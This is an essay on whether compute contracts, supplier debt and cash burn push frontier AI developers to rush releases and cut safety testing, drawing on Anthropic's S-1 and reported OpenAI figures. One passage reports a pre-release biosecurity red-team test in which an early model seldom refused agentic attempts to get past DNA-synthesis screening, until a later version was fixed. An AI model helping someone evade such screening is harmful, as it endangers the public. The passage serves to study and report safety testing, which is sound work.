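# Do debt and fixed compute bills push AI developers to release too soon?

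## What the claim says and the finance needed to test it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They need compute, meaning chips, data centers and power, to train and run those models. Developers that own too little compute sign multiyear contracts with outside suppliers, totaling hundreds of billions of dollars. Critics argue that these bills, the borrowing behind them and investors' hopes lead developers to release models sooner, press users harder for money and cut safety testing short.

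Mills (2026) summarized the argument in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and they face pressure to keep improving their models to justify the price. Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, and developers will have to outpace their rivals to earn a profit on it. This argument combines the effects of valuations, costs and competition, but competition would hurry even a company with no debt. Mills also reported that the prospect of civil or criminal liability for selling an unsafe product pushes companies the other way.

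The claim is easier to test in four pieces:

1. Developers owe large payments that they cannot avoid.
2. Meeting those payments requires revenue sooner than the developers would otherwise seek it.
3. Seeking revenue sooner means releasing models earlier or monetizing harder, that is, getting more money out of the users a company already has.
4. Earlier release or harder monetization reduces safety work.

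The claim depends on all four premises, and any one of them can be false while the rest are true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the whole claim has about a 41% chance.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and owes much of it however little its customers use. Whether Anthropic could avoid paying depends on the contract terms, not on size alone. A right to cancel, postpone or resell the capacity would weaken premise 1, and so would a record of suppliers renegotiating when a customer runs short of money.

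Premise 2 is harder to establish, because of the word "sooner". In its S-1, the registration document that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This is good evidence that Anthropic needs revenue, but poor evidence that it would have grown more slowly without the contracts. The causation may well run the other way, since a company that already meant to grow fast would sign up for a lot of compute. The pressure also depends on how much cash Anthropic has. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), counted $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can owe enormous sums over the coming years without needing next month's launch to pay any bill. The most persuasive evidence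 for premise 2 would be a payment due on a known date, too little cash to meet it, and investors unwilling to fill the gap.

A developer that needs money soon has several ways to get it without a new model. It can raise prices, sell shares, rent out spare chips or sign customers to longer contracts. Kahn reported that Anthropic has been offering businesses a discount on tokens, the fragments of text by which it bills them, in return for multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. So premise 3 needs its own evidence. It would support the premise if a developer brought a launch forward as a payment date approached, and count against it if one held back a finished model while short of cash.

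A developer can rush a launch without doing less safety work if it puts more people on the tests, automates them or runs them in parallel. Finding more compute is harder. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides a committed stock of compute among paying customers, safety research and research on new capabilities, so whatever customers use is unavailable for safety. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a more optimistic starting estimate. These figures follow from assumed values and suggest how valuable safety compute might be. But in the model a regulator sets the constraints and minimizes the risk, so the results don't show what a company short of cash would do with that compute.

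Financial incentives can also favor caution. Anthropic warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A developer that would bear such a loss itself has a financial reason to test for longer, though a weaker one if it has little left to lose.

### What happens between training and release

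To check whether testing has become shorter, we first have to define what the testing consists of. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for three settings. During research, models run in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Once employees start using a model inside the company, staff test its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitor it closely. Public release adds further protections against misuse and misbehavior at scale.

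Pre-release safety testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and behavior before it reaches users. Developers report the results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the model's launch day, November 17, covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and the capacity to improve AI systems, along with the safeguards against each kind of misuse. Outside organizations do some of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The results can affect which safeguards a developer requires. Anthropic, for instance, has identified capability thresholds in areas such as chemical and biological weapons and matches them to the security and deployment safeguards it requires.

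The timeline of one outside evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra is unusually clear. SecureBio, which tests how useful AI models would be in biological attacks, got access on October 26, 2026, and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17, 22 days after SecureBio first got access.

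SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent tries to get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, while previous pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a version that refused every request. A launch on November 2 would have come after the report but before the fix. The danger to the public would have been smaller than the 2.1% figure suggests, because every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests. But the early version lacked a second layer of protection, the model's own refusals, which matters when someone gets around the filters or has permission to work without them.

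Some test results become public only after a model's launch. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on December 1, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and reported that both models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network attack. A publication date is a poor guide to when the testing took place, so a late report is weak evidence of a rushed release.

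Release is a matter of degree. Anthropic launched one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and doesn't have those blocks. A company in a hurry could earn money from a restricted version while it keeps testing the capabilities it has held back.

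In this claim, shorter testing means fewer days between testers' first access to a near-final model and its general release, or fewer tests and repairs within those days. Both measures are useful because automated tests may now do in an afternoon what once took a week, and a long testing period achieves little if the developer ignores what the testers find.

### Fixed costs, debt and cash

An invented company has $100 million of yearly revenue and $60 million of costs, so its operating profit is $40 million. Its sales then fall by 20%. If all its costs are variable, meaning they move with sales, as they would for a business that buys compute by the hour and only when a customer wants it, costs drop to $48 million and profit also falls by 20%, to $32 million. If the costs are fixed, the company still pays $60 million and its profit halves to $20 million.

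Operating leverage is the extent to which costs stay fixed when sales change, which makes profit swing more than sales. It equals the percentage change in profit divided by the percentage change in sales, which is 1 for the company with variable costs and 2.5 (50/20) for the company with fixed costs. With fixed costs, a 20% rise in sales would likewise lift profit by 50%, which is a large part of their appeal.

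Now add a loan. The company has borrowed $150 million at 10% interest and must repay $10 million of it this year. Its debt service, the interest and principal that a borrower must pay on schedule, comes to $25 million. Leaving taxes aside, the year looks like this:

| $ million | Before the fall | Sales down 20%, variable costs | Sales down 20%, fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 | 80 |
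| Costs | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Operating profit | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Interest | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Profit after interest | 25 | 17 | 5 |
| Principal due | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cash left over | 15 | 7 | −5 |

Financial leverage is the extent to which a company relies on debt rather than its owners' money, and it magnifies the swing a second time. In the right-hand column, a 20% fall in sales becomes an 80% fall in profit after interest, and the company cannot cover its debt payments from the year's earnings.

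A take-or-pay contract turns compute into a fixed cost, because the buyer agrees to pay for a set amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. A minimum commitment gives the buyer more freedom over when to spend. Suppose the invented company has promised to spend at least $300 million over five years and buys only $48 million a year. It will have spent $240 million by the end and will then owe the supplier the remaining $60 million all at once. Take-or-pay terms also matter for premise 4. When customers leave, the developer still pays for the chips they were using, so running extra safety tests on those chips costs almost nothing, and safety work competes with sales for compute mainly when business is good.

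Frontier developers seldom face falling sales. Kahn put the rise in Anthropic's revenue at 1,300% for the first half of 2026, to $16.28 billion. The risk for these developers is that sales grow more slowly than the bills they have already agreed to pay. If the invented company signed for more capacity and its fixed costs rose from $60 million to $90 million, it would need $115 million of revenue to pay its suppliers and lenders. If its revenue stayed at $100 million, it would be $15 million short.

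A company's cash runway is the time it can keep paying its bills before it needs new money. In the right-hand column, the yearly gap is $5 million, so $20 million in the bank gives a runway of four years. A second 20% fall in sales would widen the gap to $21 million and cut the runway to about eleven months. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that people familiar with OpenAI's finances expected it to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. At the 2027 rate, each $10 billion that OpenAI raises would last three months.

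Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cited quarterly operating losses of $13.5 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. Losses are a rougher guide than cash because a company can report a loss while its bank balance grows, for instance if it pays staff partly in shares or its customers pay in advance.

Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. In an example from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, a run rate of $65 billion means about $5.4 billion in a month. That revenue isn't guaranteed to continue, because many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A supplier with a take-or-pay contract, by contrast, is owed payment even if its customer uses less.

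### Creditors, suppliers and shareholders

Borrowers must repay their creditors on set dates. If a borrower misses a payment, its creditors can typically demand the whole loan at once, seize the collateral or push the company into bankruptcy. But the borrower for AI compute is often not the developer. In June 2026 a group involving the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip company Broadcom unveiled a financing platform that sought about $35 billion to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of compute, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). When such a platform borrows the money, the lenders' first claim is on the platform, and the debt affects the developer mainly through its bill for using the chips.

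A fixed compute bill puts the developer under pressure from a supplier. A take-or-pay contract resembles debt in that the money is due whether or not the customer uses the service, but a supplier has different options from a lender when the customer cannot pay. It can cut off service or sue. It may also prefer to renegotiate, particularly if the customer is one of its largest, or if it owns part of the customer and would lose both its investment and the contract revenue in a collapse.

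A company does not owe its shareholders payment by a fixed date, so it cannot default on them if its share price falls. Shareholders influence a company by voting, selling their shares and deciding whether to put in more money. A company can limit their voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders therefore have little formal power over a release date at Anthropic, but they can still decline to buy new shares.

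The public argument often treats these pressures as one. The pressure Mills describes, to justify a multi-trillion-dollar valuation, would remain even if every supplier and lender forgave what the developers owe. Timing can help distinguish them. A launch brought forward to meet a payment date suggests pressure from lenders or suppliers, while one brought forward to precede a share sale suggests pressure from shareholders, unless the company needs the sale to make the payment.

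## Which compute commitments are truly fixed

Between late September and early November 2026, press reports put Anthropic's compute commitments at $475 billion, $518 billion, $630 billion, $750 billion and $895.4 billion. Figures for OpenAI have ranged from about $600 billion to $1.4 trillion. These totals combine payments that a developer must make whatever happens with payments it will owe only if it stays in a contract, a supplier finishes a data center or a plan goes ahead. Only the first kind of payment supports premise 1.

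Commitments fall into four classes:

| Class | When the developer must pay | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spend | Whether or not it uses the capacity | Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| Cancelable capacity | Until a notice period runs out | Anthropic's and Google's rentals from SpaceXAI |
| Payment on delivery | Once the supplier hands over working capacity | Anthropic's leases that have not started; its order of Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031 |
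| Plans and options | Only if the parties sign or approve something more | OpenAI's spending targets and parts of its 2025 chip deals |

A compute commitment can become fixed over time. A tenant typically pays no rent on an unfinished data center, but once the landlord hands it over, the tenant may owe rent every month for twenty years.

### Anthropic's minimums

The firmest figures come from Anthropic's S-1 and its amendments. The November 2 version lists minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google from April 2026 to July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon from May 2026 to April 2036, and $44.9 billion with Microsoft from November 2026 to June 2033. These minimums total $276.2 billion, about 31% of everything Anthropic has signed for (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

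Anthropic must make up any shortfall with Google or Amazon, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft hasn't delivered the capacity. It can't end an agreement because customer demand is weak or because it has decided to hold back a model for more safety tests.

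The three minimums average about $34 billion a year over the life of the contracts, but the actual payments start lower and rise. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports the November filing's payment schedule, which covers these contracts along with some chip leases and other long-term deals. Under that schedule, $5.2 billion is due in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028.

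News reports from before the S-1 were an unreliable guide to these minimums. In April, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend $100 billion to secure "up to" 5 gigawatts of compute. "Up to" applied only to the capacity, and the minimum in the filing was higher than the announced price. The Information had reported a $200 billion commitment to Google's cloud and chips, but the first S-1 gave a minimum of $114.5 billion. Zinner cautioned that the two Google figures may not cover the same agreements.

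Some of the most rigid terms concern power. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that some of Anthropic's power and data-center arrangements run for an initial 20 years on take-or-pay terms, which require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The price rises every year, and Anthropic also bears the fuel costs, with no cap, so it doesn't know how large the bill will be. The leases on its Broadcom chips last only five years, which means it will still be paying for power several generations of chips later.

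### The SpaceXAI deal

Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought the Grok developer xAI in February 2026. The bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The two agreements run into 2029, but their non-cancelable periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice.

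Anthropic can therefore avoid most of the $120.5 billion, because it could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most $3.1 billion a month from December through May, or $18.6 billion in total, on top of whatever it had paid for capacity that arrived earlier.

The two companies have already renegotiated this deal, and the new terms committed Anthropic more firmly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. SpaceX disclosed the earlier terms before its share sale in June. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, and either side could give notice from about August 2026. By October the monthly price had more than doubled and the earliest notice date had moved to January. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the original deal's short term.

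Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it cost significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that the company named this spending as a main cause of that quarter's operating loss, along with a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. A developer that avoids long commitments to stay flexible may therefore need more revenue in the short term, even if it needs less by 2030.

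The right to cancel may also be hard to use. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. The notice periods also open before much of its long-term capacity is due to arrive. If Anthropic ended its contract with SpaceXAI in the spring of 2027, it might have to turn customers away or slow its training runs.

SpaceXAI can also end the contract. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued that in a shortage it could do so and offer a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that SpaceX also bears a risk, since it would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Both are right. The contract protects Anthropic if demand for its models slumps, but if compute runs short, Anthropic could face a much larger bill at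 three months' notice.

### Payments that wait for delivery

By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. They begin between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic's strategy is to secure data-center space early and put off the larger spending on chips. A filing by TeraWulf, a data-center company, includes one such lease, which covers roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus for twenty years. Delivery stretches across 2027 and 2028, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

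Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centers that partners run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent under the five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. Even after delivery, Anthropic can postpone paying some of that rent, because Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion for the purpose, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The loan's 9% interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, which increases the total Anthropic has to pay.

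Anthropic has also committed to buy compute based on TPUs, Google's AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion. The final amount depends on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, the price and whether certain conditions are met. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments. That seems reasonable for an amount this uncertain, but even the largest totals in the filing therefore exclude a purchase that Anthropic has agreed to make.

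The November filing identifies $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a counterparty's financing, facilities or approvals, or that come with termination rights. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. The SpaceXAI agreements are presumably not in this group, since at full delivery they would cost more than $4.3 billion in two months.

A late delivery spares the developer a payment but also leaves it without chips it had planned to use. In late October Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned. If capacity meant for Anthropic is late, Anthropic can cancel that part of the contract, but it can't cancel on the grounds that a new model needs another three months of testing. Payments begin once the chips arrive.

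### Why Anthropic's totals disagree

Anthropic left its total committed spending blank in its first public S-1, on October 26. Reporters added up the contracts themselves and differed on what to include.

| Total | Filing | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations |
| $475 billion | S-1, October 26 | Future cloud purchases, including the SpaceXAI maximum |
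| $542–567 billion | S-1, October 26 | $417 billion of compute deals plus the TPU estimate |
| $630 billion | S-1, October 26 | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | S-1, October 26 | Cloud purchases plus deals to lease chips |
| $895.4 billion | First amendment, November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30, without the TPU estimate |
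| $900.9 billion | Amendment of November 10 | An update of the $895.4 billion |

Kahn's figure of $475 billion is the easiest to check. It includes $389.9 billion for four suppliers, which equals the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums in the October filing plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI. The rest covers smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. So even the lowest published total counts the SpaceXAI maximum as though Anthropic had to pay it. Kahn's higher figure of $750 billion probably comes from adding $125.2 billion of equipment leases and the top of the TPU estimate to the $475 billion, since the sum matches.

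Part of the rise from September to November reflects new commitments. *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Wang, 2026) gives the $518 billion figure. In the draft prospectus, the SpaceX deal was worth up to $84.5 billion, $36 billion less than in the October filing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Google's minimum then grew by $6.8 billion in the week between the S-1 and its first amendment. But much of the difference comes from what each total includes. Anthropic's categories overlap, so adding every figure in the filing would count some contracts twice.

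The $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion totals are the best to use, because Anthropic calculated them itself and stated the basis. The company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, the day before it priced its shares, so the final prospectus may have slightly different numbers.

Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion in cloud minimums if its suppliers deliver. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, also counts equipment leases and reaches a higher figure of about $441 billion, which is the non-cancelable 70% of the $630 billion in the seven contracts. Either amount is very large for a company with $16.96 billion in third-quarter revenue. Premise 1 therefore holds for Anthropic even if we exclude every commitment it could cancel.

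When a commitment falls due matters as much as its size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the schedule in the November 10 amendment. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to have incurred $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover the first year's bill almost twice over. A payment due in 2040 could affect a release in 2026 only by making investors worry about whether the company will be able to pay.

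### OpenAI's numbers are mostly plans

OpenAI has not published an S-1, and its best-known totals cover what it might spend. In 2025 it made deals with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave that would give it more than 20 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI executives estimated the cost at around $50 billion per gigawatt, and multiplying the two gives the roughly $1 trillion in the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. Because that figure estimates the cost of the equipment, we can't use it to work out how much OpenAI would owe if it stopped building halfway.

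Nvidia also planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which could then spend it on Nvidia's chips. If the supplier's investment arrives only as the buyer orders more chips, the investment and the orders can shrink together, even in a deal this large.

Later in 2025, chief executive Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal listed about $856 billion for 2026 through 2030, or 43% more. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, pointed out that the February number covered "compute" while the July number covered computing power and infrastructure, so the increase may be partly a matter of definition. Later reports have used $750 billion, but we can't tell whether that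 is a cut from $856 billion without knowing which years and costs it covers.

OpenAI's $600 billion figure covers fewer years than the earlier $1.4 trillion figure and was a target, which a company can lower without anyone's permission. The drop therefore doesn't show that suppliers released OpenAI from any commitments. Evidence of renegotiation would be a supplier agreeing to a smaller minimum, a later start or an earlier exit, and the headline totals contain no such evidence.

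At least one of OpenAI's chip deals still depends on a third company. The Information reported that Broadcom will finance production of the chips only if Microsoft agrees to buy roughly 40% of them, and that this condition held up $18 billion of financing. OpenAI's plan for those chips is real, but it would be wrong to count their full cost as a bill it must pay.

OpenAI's $856 billion is projected spending over five years, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion is signed obligations that last until 2045, about half of which fall before 2031. The similar totals therefore don't mean that the two companies carry the same burden. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June, and a public S-1 would let outsiders sort its contracts in the same way as Anthropic's. For now, the best evidence on fixed commitments is for Anthropic, which has the smaller cash problem.

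### When a developer can rent out its spare capacity

A legally fixed bill may still be manageable if the developer can rent the capacity to someone else. SpaceX had built data centers that Grok wasn't fully using, and it told investors that its deal with Anthropic let it earn money from idle capacity. It also rents capacity to Google for $920 million a month, as Kowalski reported in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

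At full delivery the two customers would bring in about $4 billion a month, or $48 billion a year. That fits Musk's claim that SpaceX was getting $50 billion a year in revenue from a $35 billion investment. The revenue figure doesn't account for running costs such as power and staff, but it suggests that spare capacity has put little pressure on SpaceX to rush a new version of Grok. When chips are this scarce, a company that bought too many can do good business renting out the extra ones.

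The income that offsets part of SpaceX's long-lived data center costs might not last. Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, much as Anthropic can, but SpaceX and its financiers would still have to cover the cost of building the data centers.

A developer is also likely to get the least for renting out spare compute when it most needs the money. Suppose a developer owes $100 million a month for compute but needs only 60% of it. If rents haven't changed since it signed the contract, it can rent out the other 40% for $40 million, which cuts its net bill to $60 million. If rents have halved, it recovers only $20 million and pays a net $80 million for capacity that it could now rent for $30 million. A developer whose latest model has flopped while its rivals prosper would be close to the first case. In an industry-wide slump, it would be in the second case or worse, because its rivals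 would be trying to rent out their chips too.

A developer also needs the right to re-let its compute. SpaceX can choose its tenants because it owns the chips, but a developer that buys cloud services can pass on its access only if its contract allows it. Without that right, the nearest substitute is to cut the price of its own models until customers use the spare capacity. This is a way of selling harder, which is part of what critics fear.

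Using idle capacity for research gives the developer something valuable for its money, possibly including extra safety tests, but it doesn't lower the bill or bring in cash. If the research goes into new capabilities, it may also make the next model ready sooner. A developer with $130 billion in the bank can afford to give its spare chips to researchers for a year, but one with three months of cash left would probably have to look for customers instead.

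## Who owes the debt behind AI computing

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, although it had signed $321.4 billion of leases. Other companies buy the chips, put up the buildings and borrow most of the money. Their lenders could hurry a model's release only if these companies pass the pressure to repay on to the developer.

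### One dollar from lender to chip

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the money in the chip-leasing deal that Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom arranged for Anthropic. Suppose an insurance company lends one dollar to AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle, which is a separate company set up to borrow money, own the chips and lease them out. AI XPV spends the dollar on racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic uses the chips, sells access to its models and pays rent. AI XPV uses the rent to repay the insurer's dollar with interest.

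AI XPV is the borrower, while Anthropic signs only the lease. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds (investment funds that make loans) have committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. They pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027.

Five sets of project companies have also borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic's chips. At one site, Lake Mariner, the borrowers belong to the data-center developer TeraWulf. These companies own the buildings and rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which charges Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

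A large cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon can borrow in its own name, without a separate vehicle, to build a data center and sell the computing to a developer. Its lenders can rely on the income from its other businesses. 吕 (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* that newer cloud companies, which borrow to buy chips and then rent them out, are more exposed to the loss of a big customer.

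### Who loses first if Anthropic stops paying

AI XPV's debt is divided into three slices, called tranches. The $6 billion A1 tranche pays one percentage point more than US Treasury bonds, and the $24 billion A2 tranche pays 5.75%. Both are senior, so their holders are repaid before holders of the $4.5 billion B tranche, who earn 8.5% for taking more risk.

Broadcom backs the senior notes. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then pays the senior lenders whatever they are still owed. Broadcom's quarterly report puts the most it could pay at $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Broadcom does not back the B lenders. Apollo holds about $800 million of equity, the owners' own money, which takes losses before any of the lenders do.

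Suppose Anthropic defaults with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, and Broadcom has the racks sold. Leaving aside legal costs and unpaid interest, the losses would be:

| Racks sell for | Equity | B lenders | Broadcom | Senior lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $20 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
| Nothing | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

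Actual losses would probably be smaller than in the bottom row, because the debt shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. But nobody knows what used TPUs would sell for, and Cape Fear Advisors found no filing that estimates it. An industry-wide slump would lower resale prices as well as rents.

Broadcom's support makes the borrowing cheaper, but it protects the lenders, not Anthropic. Anthropic also rents chips from Broadcom. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due at once. The same defaults could limit its use of the loan Broadcom has promised it to pay the rent. Anthropic therefore has strong reasons to keep paying even where another company protects its lenders.

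### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site

Nvidia has made a similar guarantee for a huge data-center campus in southern Ohio, where SB Energy will own the buildings and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. In July 2026, press reports put the guarantee at up to $250 billion. Nvidia signed in August for no more than $105 billion and changed what the guarantee covers, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). The guarantee now covers the value of the completed data centers, while OpenAI alone owes the rent.

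The guarantee applies only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find a new tenant at the same price and, if it can't, try to sell the building. If Nvidia has guaranteed the building's value at $10 billion and it sells for $7 billion, Nvidia pays SB Energy the $3 billion difference, and OpenAI then owes Nvidia that amount. If OpenAI is bankrupt, Nvidia will probably recover only part of it.

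Nvidia's compensation for taking this risk includes a stake in SB Energy and the exclusive right to supply chips for the first half of the site. AMD and Anthropic may make a similar arrangement, in which AMD would back some of the debt for future data centers, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. A chip company that financially backs its customer's data centers earns more if the customer grows and loses more if the customer fails.

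The Ohio guarantee is too recent to have affected any release. Nvidia's finance chief said it would take effect in phases as data centers become ready for service, with the first expected in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, Jon Peddie Research reported. Nvidia's exposure then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Together, Nvidia's guarantees for its partners could cost it at most $118 billion, and it had paid nothing under them by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

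### What the suppliers owe and what they pay for it

By November 2025, OpenAI's partners had borrowed $58 billion. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) attributes $30 billion of this to SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave, and $28 billion to the investment firm Blue Owl and the data-center builder Crusoe. The widely quoted total of $96 billion, from the *Financial Times* analysis that Edwards breaks down, also includes $38 billion that was still under discussion with banks.

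That total is now a year old. Since then, lenders have committed almost $50 billion to AI XPV and the five building projects for Anthropic alone, and OpenAI has signed the Ohio lease. Adding these deals to the $96 billion wouldn't give a reliable current total, because some of the talks may have failed and borrowers may have repaid or replaced older loans.

A supplier's debt can be large relative to its revenue. CoreWeave's accounts for the third quarter of 2025 showed $14 billion of debt, and it expected $5 billion of revenue for the year. At an assumed interest rate of 10%, interest would come to $1.4 billion a year, or 28% of that revenue. Investors also saw a much greater risk of default at CoreWeave than at Oracle. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 6.4% of the insured amount per year, compared with about 1% for Oracle's. More recent results from Oracle, CoreWeave and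 SoftBank are a better guide to their current debts.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together took on $121 billion of new debt in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. Much of what they have promised to pay isn't on their balance sheets yet. Fortune (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's counted about $662 billion of data-center leases that hadn't started. These future rents are a different kind of obligation from bonds, so a combined total would be misleading, but they also commit the companies to regular payments.

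Interest rates on recent deals vary widely:

| Borrowing | Amount | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| AI XPV's A2 notes, with Broadcom's support | $24 billion | 5.75% |
| Meta's bonds for a data center in west Texas | $12.55 billion | 7.5% |
| TeraWulf's Lake Mariner debt | $3.2 billion | 7.75% |
| AI XPV's B notes, without Broadcom's support | $4.5 billion | 8.5% |
| Broadcom's loan to Anthropic | Up to $42 billion | 9% |
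| Planned Blackstone debt for more Anthropic chips | $9 billion | Yield above 10% |

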